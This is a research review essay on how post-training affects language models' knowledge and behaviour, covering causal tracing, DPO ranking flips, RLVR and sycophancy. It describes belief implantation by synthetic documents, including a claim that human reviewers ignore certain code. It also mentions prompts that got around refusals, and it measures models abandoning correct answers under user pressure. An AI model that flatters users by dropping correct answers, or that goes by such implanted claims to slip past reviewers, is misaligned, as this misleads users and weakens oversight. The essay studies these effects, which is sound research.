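In the short-answer experiments, the reward models and the language models started from the same base model. If they have the same gaps in knowledge, reward model errors caused by those gaps will fall mostly on questions where the language model is also unsure. A reward model that scores agreement too highly could still be wrong on questions that both models can answer.

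### What changes inside the model

If post-training mostly leaves knowledge unchanged, base and post-trained models should process facts in similar ways. Du and colleagues compared the two in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families, including versions whose only post-training was SFT.

The researchers used causal tracing to find where a model handles a fact. They gave it a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France". They then reran the false statement, replacing the activations at one position and layer with those from the true statement. If this made the model more likely to call the false statement true, that position and layer carried information about the fact. Repeating this for every position and layer produced a map of where the model carried that information.

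The maps for the base Llama model and its fully post-trained version had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the post-trained model's activations often failed in the base model. Post-training had therefore added new ways of representing facts while keeping the old ones usable.

Post-training also preserved the direction in the model's activations that separates true from false statements. On statements about cities, a probe trained on the base model classified the post-trained model's activations with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for a probe trained on the post-trained model itself. Adding the base model's direction to the post-trained model's activations switched its answers between true and false about as well as adding its own direction did.

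Refusal was different, because removing the post-trained Llama model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%. However, adding the base model's direction to the SFT model made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, so some of the base model's refusal mechanism still worked after SFT.

These comparisons suggest that training can change how a model responds without reorganizing the facts it draws on, but they don't show that its margins stayed the same. Du and colleagues rescaled each map to its own range before comparing them, so halving every effect wouldn't have changed the correlation. A direction for truth can likewise stay in place while individual statements move along it. Post-training also rewards refusals of harmful requests but rarely rewards false statements about cities, so the difference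 between the two results may reflect what training rewarded and have little to do with the base model's confidence.

The training method may also matter. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) concludes that SFT can reorganize the representations behind a behavior more readily than DPO, which may often change the behavior while preserving more of those representations.

Du and colleagues had less success explaining how post-training changes a model's confidence. This matters because Huang and colleagues found that post-training makes confident errors more common. Du and colleagues examined "entropy neurons", which make a prediction more or less concentrated without changing which token ranks first. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so these neurons don't explain the change in confidence.

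### Implanting false beliefs

The strongest evidence that confident knowledge is not generally protected comes from researchers who deliberately tried to overwrite it. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true. A language model used this description to produce about 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the claim were true. The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to predict these documents, as in pretraining. They say a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with that claim in a wide range of contexts.

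They succeeded with all but the most implausible claims. In another experiment, they taught the model false instructions for making ricin and other dangerous things. When prompts got around its refusals, the model almost always gave the false instructions instead of the true ones.

Slocum and colleagues applied a similar method to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, with 24 false claims in four categories. They asked the model direct questions, gave it tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. They also trained probes on a smaller model to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements, and tested each probe on a claim left out of its training data.

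| Type of false claim | Example | Under questioning and debate | Could probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually persisted | No, for every claim |
| Earlier event | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually persisted | No, for three of five claims |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually persisted | Yes |
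| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under scrutiny | Yes |

The claims in the first row contradicted nothing in the model's training data, so they provide little evidence about overwriting knowledge. Claims in the next two categories did contradict it, and models still came to believe them quite deeply. A model that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven and when it estimated a bakery's maintenance costs. Telling models that they had just been trained on something false, and asking them to reason from first principles, made little difference for most claims. In tests with a reasoning model, longer reasoning didn't consistently help either, and models changed position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

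Models adopted egregious falsehoods less consistently. Both groups found that a model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems. Yet Wang and colleagues' model recognized the true law when it saw descriptions of both laws, and Slocum and colleagues' model could identify the false law as an error when asked to critique a text. The success rate for such a claim therefore depends heavily on the question. Probes could detect these claims, but this doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, because the synthetic documents may have left other traces.

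Teaching the model egregious claims also required more varied documents. One such false claim was that human reviewers always ignore code that follows a certain kind of comment. After training on 40,000 different documents, the model's answers to open questions agreed with this claim 80% of the time, compared with 50% after equally long training on 2,000 documents repeated many times. For more plausible claims, the smaller set worked about as well as the larger one.

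Slocum and colleagues tested models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models adopted the false claims at least as readily as smaller ones in the same family. The larger models' better knowledge may have given training a wider margin to overcome, but they may also have learned more from each document.

Just putting a false claim in the prompt worked much less well. Models used the claim but often abandoned it in debate. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested an intermediate method that trains a model to accept whatever facts its prompt lists. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but under repeated challenges models abandoned these beliefs more easily than those learned from training on documents about a single claim.

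### How far this counts against the claim

These experiments show that fine-tuning can change what a model firmly knows. They are weaker evidence about ordinary preference optimization, which uses different data and a different objective.

The documents averaged about 500 tokens each, so 40,000 of them contain about 20 million tokens about a single claim. False beliefs typically appeared after 1 to 5 million tokens. By comparison, the DPO experiments described earlier used 3,000 to 5,000 response pairs in total. A preference dataset may never mention gravity, and is unlikely to repeat the same error about it thousands of times.

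The training objective was also better suited to overwriting facts than reinforcement learning or preference optimization. Training on documents raises the probability of every token in the text, including those that state the false claim, and the updates are strongest where the model gives high probability to a different token. Reinforcement learning can't reward a false claim until the model produces it. Preference optimization usually penalizes moving far from a reference model, and these experiments had no such penalty.

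However, the boundary between the two kinds of training isn't fixed. Anthropic aligns its Claude models using synthetic documents along with SFT and reinforcement learning, so a claim about all of post-training has to cover training on synthetic documents too.

The results show a limit on the weak reading that already followed from the arithmetic, since a large enough shift in log-odds overcomes any margin. It is harder to tell whether they support the strong reading. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to a false claim before training predicted how well the claim took hold afterwards, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most of their measures. But the same pattern would appear if training shifted the log-odds equally for every claim. A shift of 5 against the true answer lowers its probability from 88% to 5%, but from 99.9% only to 87%, so in the second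 case training would seem to have failed to implant the false claim.

Egregious claims may also be harder to implant because they conflict with more of the model's other knowledge. An inverse cube law conflicts with much else the model knows about orbits, whereas few other facts depend on whether a golfer changed tours. To separate this explanation from confidence, researchers could measure the log-odds after training on different numbers of documents, comparing claims that start with different margins but conflict with similar amounts of other knowledge. If the log-odds moved more slowly for answers with larger margins, that would support the strong reading.

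The context of the training examples also mattered. Slocum and colleagues trained some models on conversations that asserted a false claim, with an instruction at the top to pretend that the claim was true. When they removed the instruction, the models stopped asserting the claim. A warning that a document was false, without an instruction to pretend, reduced the effect of training only for egregious claims. A model can therefore learn to assert something in one setting and keep its original answer in others, so tests of what it knows should include settings that differ from its training.

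## Experiments that set the starting probability of a behavior

The experiments on implanted beliefs did not separate the effect of a claim's starting probability from the effect of its conflicts with the model's other knowledge. Researchers can isolate the effect of starting probability by making copies of a model, varying how often each one shows a particular behavior, and then training them all in the same way.

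If the copies end up behaving differently, the starting probability is the most likely cause, though the procedure that changes it may also change other things in the model.

### One sentence, several starting points

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues varied how likely four Qwen models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, were to write one exact sentence, the line about a box of chocolates from the film *Forrest Gump*. To make the sentence more likely, they ran SFT on film quotes, with this line making up 20% of the examples. To make it less likely, they trained another copy to increase its loss on the line, the reverse of SFT. They left a third copy unmodified.

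All the copies then went through RLVR with a sparse reward. A response earned credit only if it contained the whole sentence, and it lost up to half of that credit for extra words. The table gives the probability of the sentence before and after RLVR, based on 10,000 samples.

| Model | Raised copy | Unmodified copy | Suppressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
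| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

The clearest comparison is in Qwen3-8B. The unmodified copy never wrote the sentence in 10,000 samples, either before or after RLVR, while the copy with a raised starting probability learned to write it every time.

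Comparisons between models are less reliable because the models also differ in size and pretraining. The unmodified Qwen2-7B made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned quickly. The researchers say that the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B failed entirely, but their table shows the behavior's probability rising twentyfold, to 10%. According to the idealized equation from Sinha and colleagues, a behavior that starts at 0.48% needs about six times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 3.52%. The smaller model may have needed a longer run.

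In Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2-1.5B, RLVR with the same reward shifted the log-odds of the sentence less in the copy where the sentence was rarer, as the strong reading predicts. For Qwen3-1.7B, the log-odds rose by 6.1 in the raised copy and 3.1 in the unmodified one. For Qwen2-1.5B, they rose by 5.0 and 0.8. Qwen2-7B showed the opposite pattern, with a rise of 6.4 in the raised copy and 10.2 in the unmodified one, but both copies ended above 99%, so those shifts mostly reflect where each copy started.

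### What a dense reward changes

To test whether partial credit would help, Clay and colleagues replaced the sparse reward with a dense one based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the response into the target. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8%, compared with 10.0% under the sparse reward, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0% instead of 0.71%. The unmodified Qwen3-8B stayed at zero, as did every suppressed copy.

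The dense reward gives almost full credit for a near copy of the sentence, and the raised Qwen3-1.7B wrote the exact sentence less often under it than under the sparse reward.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with a problem from the 2025 AIME, which is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The answer is 117. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. For the dense reward, a larger language model checked each solution for five milestones, such as setting up the factorization. Later milestones earned more, so that stopping after the easy steps would earn little. All five together were worth 0.6, and the right answer was worth 1. An answer of 118, which results from counting (0, 0) twice, also earned 0.6.

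| Copy | Before RLVR | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Suppressed | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Each figure comes from 128 samples, so under the sparse reward the unmodified copy went from about 5 right answers to 13. Some of that difference could be luck, but the rise to 92.2% is too large for luck to explain. The sparse-reward results also show that RLVR has no fixed starting probability above which it succeeds. RLVR taught one model to produce a sentence that started at 3.5%, but raised another model's success on the math problem only from 3.9% to about 10%.

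With the dense reward, the suppressed copy's average reward rose to about 0.6, the most a response could earn without the right answer, but the copy never answered 117 in the final test. Partial credit had apparently trained it to do nearly everything that earned reward except give the suppressed answer.

A dense reward can therefore overcome a low starting probability, but only if partial successes lead the model to the full behavior. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph-search task that their model never solved. Neither dense rewards nor incentives for more varied responses helped, but adding easier examples to the training set did, without any change to the algorithm.

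*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model in two stages on problems where it had never passed all of the automatic tests. The first stage rewarded the share of tests passed, and the model made some progress but soon leveled off. The second stage rewarded passing every test, and after a period of exploration the model suddenly found a strategy that worked.

Preference optimization with a reward model usually has a dense reward, because the reward model can give every response a different score. If the reward model scores agreement too highly, a partial concession such as "you may have a point" could score higher than a flat correction. Training could then move the model first toward partial concessions and then toward full agreement, even if it almost never agreed with the user's error at first.

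### Rankings that DPO rarely reverses

DPO avoids the sampling problem because its training data contain both the preferred and the rejected response. Yet Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that DPO rarely reverses a model's preferences, which suggests that failure to sample the alternative is not the only barrier. They measured the starting probabilities for each pair of responses before training but did not set them.

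One study trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on a public dataset of human preferences, three times each, and tracked a sample of 1,000 training pairs. It counted a pair as correctly ranked if the model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. When the loss on held-out pairs was at its lowest, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had flipped to the correct ranking. More flipped later, but by then the model was overfitting.

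Their theorem says how low the loss on a pair must fall before its ranking flips. Let c be the reference model's error, meaning the log-odds by which it favors the rejected response. The ranking is correct if and only if the DPO loss on that pair is at most

log(1 + exp(−β × c))

This follows from the DPO loss on the pair, log(1 + exp(−β × G)), where G is again the increase in the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. The ranking flips when G reaches c. Before training, G is zero, so the loss is 0.69 for every pair. The table illustrates this for β = 0.1.

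| Reference model's error (log-odds) | Loss needed to flip the ranking | Strength of the update at that point, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 54% |
| 20 | 0.13 | 24% |
| 50 | 0.007 | 1.3% |

Training can thus reduce the average loss substantially while leaving most of the large errors. This protects confident rankings, but not in the way the strong reading requires, because training pushes a pair less the further it has already moved, whatever its original error. A shift of 8 flips a pair with an error of 5 but leaves a pair with an error of 50 almost as wrong as before.

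Chen and colleagues also calculated what share of pairs a model would rank correctly if training reached its exact optimum on perfect preference data. For four public models, the median estimates ranged from 93% to 99%, but the models actually ranked only 40% to 42% correctly. Their training had ended far from the optimum, so a calculation based on the optimum would greatly overstate how many confident rankings real training reverses.

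### Are rankings the same as behavior?

The ranking of two complete responses is a poor measure of what a model will do. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so longer responses tend to have lower probabilities. If the preferred response contains 20 extra tokens, each with a probability of 50%, those tokens alone put it 14 log-odds units behind. Such a gap doesn't mean the model is confident about any fact or habit. The pairs hardest to flip were much longer than the easy ones. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length raised the four models' accuracy to 53% or 54%, so length explains only part of the poor result.

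The model will also almost never write either response word for word. Chen and colleagues measured behavior more directly by having GPT-4 judge how often the trained model's responses beat a baseline's. This win rate rose early in DPO training, when ranking accuracy had improved only modestly, so a model's responses can improve while most of its wrong rankings remain uncorrected. Later in training, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

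*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds that a pair's ratio can shift toward the preferred response while both responses lose probability, as Ren and Sutherland had observed. The model's behavior then depends on which responses outside the pair gain probability.

The original experiment used only one training dataset. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar problem with a newer model, Llama 3 8B, and different data. After DPO, the model ranked 55.9% of evaluation pairs correctly. The researchers attribute this to DPO's updates shrinking before the model has corrected the ranking of a wrongly ranked pair.

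To address this, a modified loss treats the reference model as neutral between the two responses in any pair it ranks wrongly. Ranking accuracy rose to 60.4%, and a judge preferred the new model's responses to the DPO model's in 55.9% of comparisons. With β at 0.1, the modified loss makes the first update on a pair with an error of 50 almost twice as strong as the first update on an evenly ranked pair. This small change to the objective therefore makes training push hardest against confident wrong rankings, the opposite of what the strong reading predicts.

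The results in *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) seem to contradict this. Emphasizing correctly ranked pairs worked better than ordinary DPO, while emphasizing wrongly ranked pairs worked worse. However, the ranking in the FocalPO loss depends on how the probabilities of the two responses have changed relative to the reference model. Every pair is tied on that measure when training starts, so it can't identify the pairs on which the reference model was confidently wrong.

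Preference training can still improve rankings on average. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reports that training on ranked responses brought models' rankings closer to the target order across model families and sizes. The average could improve even if training corrected few of the largest errors.

### Does early success predict later gains?

A model's success rate before reinforcement learning roughly indicates what it can learn from that training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled this rate indirectly by choosing the pretraining data. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on synthetic word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained them further with GRPO on problems of varying difficulty.

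On problems from the pretraining range, reinforcement learning made the model right more often on its first attempt. It did not increase the share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts, which was already close to the maximum. On harder problems, the best results came from training at the model's "edge of competence", on problems with 11 to 14 operations that the base model could sometimes solve. This training raised the share solved at least once in 128 attempts by up to 42 percentage points.

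They also varied how often pretraining included two-operation problems in a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When these problems made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning did not extend the model's skills to the new setting. When they made up 1%, it did, even for problems with 20 operations.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) applied RLVR to a model with 1 billion parameters at different points in its pretraining. When the model had been pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, RLVR raised its first-attempt accuracy on grade-school math problems from about 2% to 18%. Some runs on early checkpoints failed, although they differed from the successful ones only in their random seed. Checkpoints that solved more problems before RLVR also solved more afterwards.

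That last result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model that starts higher will also end higher if every model gains the same amount. On a harder math test, a 4-billion-parameter model started with higher scores than the smaller model but gained no more from RLVR. Adding 10 billion tokens of math-rich text to the smaller model's pretraining increased the gains much more than using the larger model did.

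Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on one logic puzzle at a time. If the model had solved the puzzle in 5 of 16 attempts before training, or even in 1 of 16, its success rate on that puzzle rose to a high level within a few dozen steps. It also improved on other puzzles of the same type. The algorithm had nothing to learn from when the model never solved the puzzle.

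Yet the model also made large gains from a low average success rate. Training on a full set of logic puzzles raised its accuracy from 1.5% to 42.6%, a bigger increase than on a set of math problems (40.8% to 71.0%). Early in training, few puzzles in each batch had both right and wrong answers, so the researchers repeated those puzzles to fill the batch. An average of 1.5% can include some puzzles that the model solves fairly often, and these may have been enough to get training started.

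In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained the model only on its wrong answers, making them less likely, or only on its right answers, making them more likely. On the math problems, both methods worked almost as well as ordinary training, reaching 68.7% accuracy with wrong answers and 70.3% with right answers. On the logic puzzles, training on wrong answers left accuracy at 1.5%, while training on right answers raised it to 24.8%. Making wrong answers less likely mainly raises the probability of other answers that were already likely, and on the logic puzzles those rarely included the right one.

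### Undecided, or almost never

People might call a model uncertain both when it recommends wine half the time and flowers the other half, and when it solves a puzzle once in 200 attempts. Reinforcement learning works very differently in these two cases, because nearly every group of eight responses contains both recommendations, but only about 4% of groups contain a solved puzzle.

Entropy doesn't distinguish these cases. Suppose two models each give the rewarded response 0.5% of the time. The first gives one other response the remaining 99.5% of the time, so its entropy is only 0.05 bits. The second spreads the remaining 99.5% evenly over a thousand other responses, so its entropy is about 10 bits. The second model is far less certain, but in an idealized setup with a separate score for each response, the log-odds of its rewarded response rise only half as fast. Training raises the rewarded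 response's score in both models and lowers the scores of the other responses, but the lowering has little effect when it is spread over a thousand responses.

Reinforcement learning therefore depends on how often the model shows the rewarded behavior, and much less on the entropy of its other responses. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to reach a compatible conclusion. In that equation, selection changes how common a trait is in proportion to the covariance between having the trait and reproducing successfully. Reinforcement learning acts as selection by making some sampled responses more likely than others. If every response has the trait, or none does, the covariance is zero. In language models trained with GRPO, the equation's estimates closely tracked the changes in sampled traits.

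In Pokharel and Agrawal's experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B gave up many of its right answers when challenged. If its response to the same challenge also varies between samples, a group of eight responses will usually include some that keep the right answer and some that give it up. Reinforcement learning can then start changing how often the model gives up right answers from the first batch, even if the model would almost never answer the question wrong without a challenge.

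## Sycophancy on firmly and loosely held answers

Sycophancy means siding with a user's view against the answer the model would otherwise give. It is a useful test of the claim because researchers can measure how confident a model is in an answer, have a user dispute that answer, and compare base and post-trained versions of the same model. Pokharel and Agrawal's experiment could not compare the two versions.

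Whether the model keeps its answer depends on the answer's margin over the rival answer, in log-odds, and on the push, meaning how much the user's message reduces that margin while the model's weights stay fixed. The model switches to the rival only if the push exceeds the margin.

Suppose a base model favors Canberra over Sydney as Australia's capital by a margin of 2.3, as in the earlier example. The user writes "I think it's Sydney", which pushes the model toward Sydney by 3. Sydney now leads by 0.7, making it twice as likely as Canberra. Suppose post-training then raises the original margin to 6 and the push to 4. Canberra still leads by 2 after the user's message, even though the message moves the model further than before. Someone who counted only changed answers would wrongly conclude that the model had become harder to influence.

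### Larger margins, similar susceptibility

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured both quantities in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question offered the right answer and one plausible wrong answer. They kept a question only if the model preferred the right option without pressure and had produced the right answer in at least one of 20 free-form attempts. Then they added one of 13 kinds of pressure to the prompt.

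Eight of these endorsed the wrong answer. An expert's endorsement flipped 55% of answers, a random person's 46%, a bribe 33% and a majority opinion 21%. When the user endorsed the wrong answer, the flip rate rose from 17% for a very unsure user to 47% for a very sure one. The other five gave only social context, such as the user being a professor, and each flipped less than 1% of answers.

The researchers could match 23 base models with post-trained versions of the same size. On identical questions, post-training reduced the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%. The margin grew by a median of 10.75. The push also grew, by a median of 2.67, so the flip rate fell because of larger margins, not weaker pushes.

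Part of the growth in both the margin and the push reflects a change of scale. If post-training doubled all of a model's log-odds, the margin and the push would both double, and the same answers would flip. De Marez and colleagues therefore divided each model's figures by the spread of its own margins. On that scale, the margin still rose by 1.10 units, while the push fell by 0.15, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Post-training had therefore widened the models' margins but had not clearly reduced how far pressure shifted them.

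Post-training helped fairly consistently in models above 7 billion parameters, but below that size it helped some models a little and made others much worse. The post-trained version had a lower flip rate under its most damaging kind of pressure in 17 of the 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. The overall fall of 7 percentage points therefore describes these models well but predicts the effect on a new model poorly. The paired comparison also covers only 87 distinct questions.

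A larger typical margin doesn't guarantee fewer flips either, because the flip rate depends on how many answers are close to flipping. Under bribery, the typical margin grew much larger after post-training, yet the flip rate fell by only 0.7 points. Post-training stopped 327 answers from flipping that had flipped in the base models, but 301 that had previously held now flipped.

These results also suggest a possible drawback of correcting overconfidence. If large margins keep a model from giving up correct answers, training that shrinks those margins could make the model easier to persuade that a correct answer is wrong. De Marez and colleagues raise but do not test this possibility.

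### Objections after the model has answered

In those experiments, the pressure appeared in the same prompt as the question. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) also applied it after the model had answered. They tested 13 checkpoints on four multiple-choice datasets. The checkpoints came from five lineages, each consisting of a base model and its post-trained descendants. For each checkpoint, they sorted the questions it answered correctly into five equal groups by the correct answer's margin over a particular wrong option.

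Adding "I think the answer is B" to the prompt shifted models toward B by amounts that differed at most two- or threefold between firmly and loosely held answers. The models' initial leads for their preferred answers differed much more, so models flipped far more often on loosely held answers. Post-training had multiplied these leads by between 2 and 20, depending on the lineage and dataset, so post-trained models flipped less often than their base models even though the suggestion influenced them no less.

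The base models already gave more weight to some sources than to others. The researchers compared ten pairs of wordings, such as an endorsement by a professor and one by a stranger who is almost always wrong, to see which had the stronger effect. The same wording had the stronger effect in the base and released models in 196 of 200 comparisons. But much of this apparent deference may be simple priming. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" alone had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. Post-training increased the weight of endorsements by professors and users in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but hardly changed it in the Llama 3.1 lineage.

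In conversation, a large margin still made an answer less likely to change, but it no longer reliably prevented a change. After the model answered, the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or suggesting another option. The base models changed at most 20% of their right answers in nearly every group, and almost none in the firmest group. The released models changed more than half of their loosest answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

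When the user instead replied "I think the answer is X", where X was a wrong option, margins mattered even less for most post-trained models. The table shows how many of their firmest answers the models changed.

| Lineage | Base model | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Could not be measured | All, at every stage |
| Mistral | None | Nearly all |
| Llama 3.1 | About half | Nearly all (Instruct), one third to three quarters (Tülu 3) |
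| Qwen2.5 | More than the post-trained model | About a quarter |

Qwen2.5 Instruct is the exception, since it gave up nearly all of its most loosely held answers but only about a quarter of its most firmly held ones. Post-training therefore doesn't necessarily make a model give up answers regardless of confidence.

The main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, read a single letter from each answer, and stopped after two turns. Models that reason before answering or face repeated objections might behave differently. Size alone may not help much, since the influence of a claim in the prompt did not shrink in Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters.

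*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) reports about 760,000 controlled trials on eleven frontier models. A user's message had several times more effect on answers near the tipping point than on other answers. But in the most affected cases, about half of the total effect came from questions on which the model was certain.

### Did post-training overturn a confident behavior?

The conversation results are the clearest evidence against the claim holding for all behavior. If post-training mainly changed behavior where the base model was uncertain, the answers the base model kept most reliably should have changed least. But in the Mistral lineage, the base model kept all of its firmest answers when the user named an alternative, and the released model gave up nearly all of them.

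The questions are grouped by each checkpoint's own margins, so the firmest group doesn't contain the same questions before and after post-training. This matters little for Mistral, because the released model gave up nearly all its answers in every group. The answers it gave up must include most of those that the base model had held firmly and the released model initially got right.

Accuracy on the plain questions hardly fell on any dataset, and the margins on those questions grew, so post-training had not erased the facts. The weak reading can therefore hold for the model's answer to a plain question but fail for its final answer after the user objects.

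However, only Mistral shows such a clean reversal. Llama 3.1's base model already gave up half its firmest answers when the user named an alternative, so the weak reading would predict the released version's rise to nearly all. Qwen2.5 became more resistant on its firmest answers, and OLMo 2 has no baseline. The bare objection provides broader but less dramatic evidence. All three base models that could be measured kept nearly all their firmest answers, and their released versions usually gave up more. If a base model gives up 2% of such answers and its post-trained version gives up 52%, the log-odds of yielding rise by about 4.

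A defender of the claim could reply that the base models had no settled way of responding to objections. A base model has not learned to act as an assistant, so it may keep its answer in this case without having a general tendency to keep its answers when challenged. It may be repeating the letter it has already written, since mentioning an option makes that option more likely. On this view, post-training settled how the models respond to objections, which pretraining had left open.

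*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) provides some support for this reply. Huang and Cai followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, using 240 short moral dilemmas. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, had the user oppose it, and compared the effect with that of a neutral remark. The comparison showed how much each checkpoint yielded to the user overall and on which dilemmas it yielded most.

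In most lineages, the second pattern did not settle during pretraining, and even neighboring checkpoints shared little of it. The researchers then tried to predict the released model's pattern, starting from how an earlier checkpoint answered without pressure. Adding the base model's pattern of yielding typically removed only 3% of the remaining error. In most training recipes that included DPO, adding the pattern measured after DPO removed between 78% and 97%.

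Two models built on the same Llama 3.1 8B base can respond very differently to a user's disagreement. One dilemma describes someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy. An opposing opinion from the user raised the probability of the model abandoning its first verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's Instruct model.

So pretraining may plausibly leave responses to objections undecided. But the reply needs a definition of "undecided" that doesn't depend on what post-training later does. Mistral's base model kept its firmest answers almost every time, which counts as confident behavior by the probability measures used for facts. One could count a behavior as decided only if it stays the same across prompt formats and neighboring pretraining checkpoints. That would make the claim narrower and easier to test, but the claim would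 then give no assurance about how a model responds to disagreement.

### At which stage does sycophancy arise?

Researchers have disputed the origin of sycophancy for several years. *Are You Sure?* (2023) challenged models' answers in conversation and asked whether their reversals came only from fine-tuning data or also from pretraining. Many researchers have since blamed preference optimization, because people who compare responses tend to favor agreement. The studies from 2026 reach different conclusions, partly because they apply different kinds of pressure.

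In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) scored three open model families for sycophancy after each main stage of training. They measured how often a model abandoned right answers to math and medical questions after a rebuttal, sided with a user's stated opinion, or showed "social sycophancy", such as validating users and accepting their assumptions. Scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

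| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimization | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
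| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference optimization raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increase after SFT came from OLMo 3's RLVR stage, which added 11.7 points on opinions. Scores for base models are the least reliable because those models often produced malformed responses that the researchers had to filter out.

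The high rebuttal scores for base models seem to contradict Yao and colleagues' results. Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Tülu 3, gave up 59% of its right answers after the rebuttals, but no more than 20% in any of Yao and colleagues' groups after "Are you sure?" Much of the difference may come from the wording. Some rebuttals, such as "I think it's...", suggested a different answer, and Yao and colleagues found that the same base model gave up about half its answers when the user suggested another. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the effect of the user's disagreement from that of the suggested answer and found that, for short factual answers, the suggested answer had almost all of the effect.

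Preference optimization had a large effect in Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They challenged OLMo 3 7B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly. The model gave up 12% of its answers after SFT and 32% after DPO.

The DPO data contained no examples of a model giving in to such a challenge. But in nearly half the pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, and the larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. A model trained on such pairs gave up 35% of its answers. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels reduced that to 0.6%. SFT on the preferred responses produced less than half of DPO's increase.

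Here, training on one set of prompts changed the response to another. This also helps explain why the effect of preference optimization varies between models. Tülu 3, whose developers had used responses from a wider mix of models, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO. When Blank and colleagues repeated that stage with responses from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. Yao and colleagues also found that different models yielded most to a bare objection after different stages. Tülu 3 yielded most after SFT and less after DPO, while OLMo 2 yielded more after every stage.

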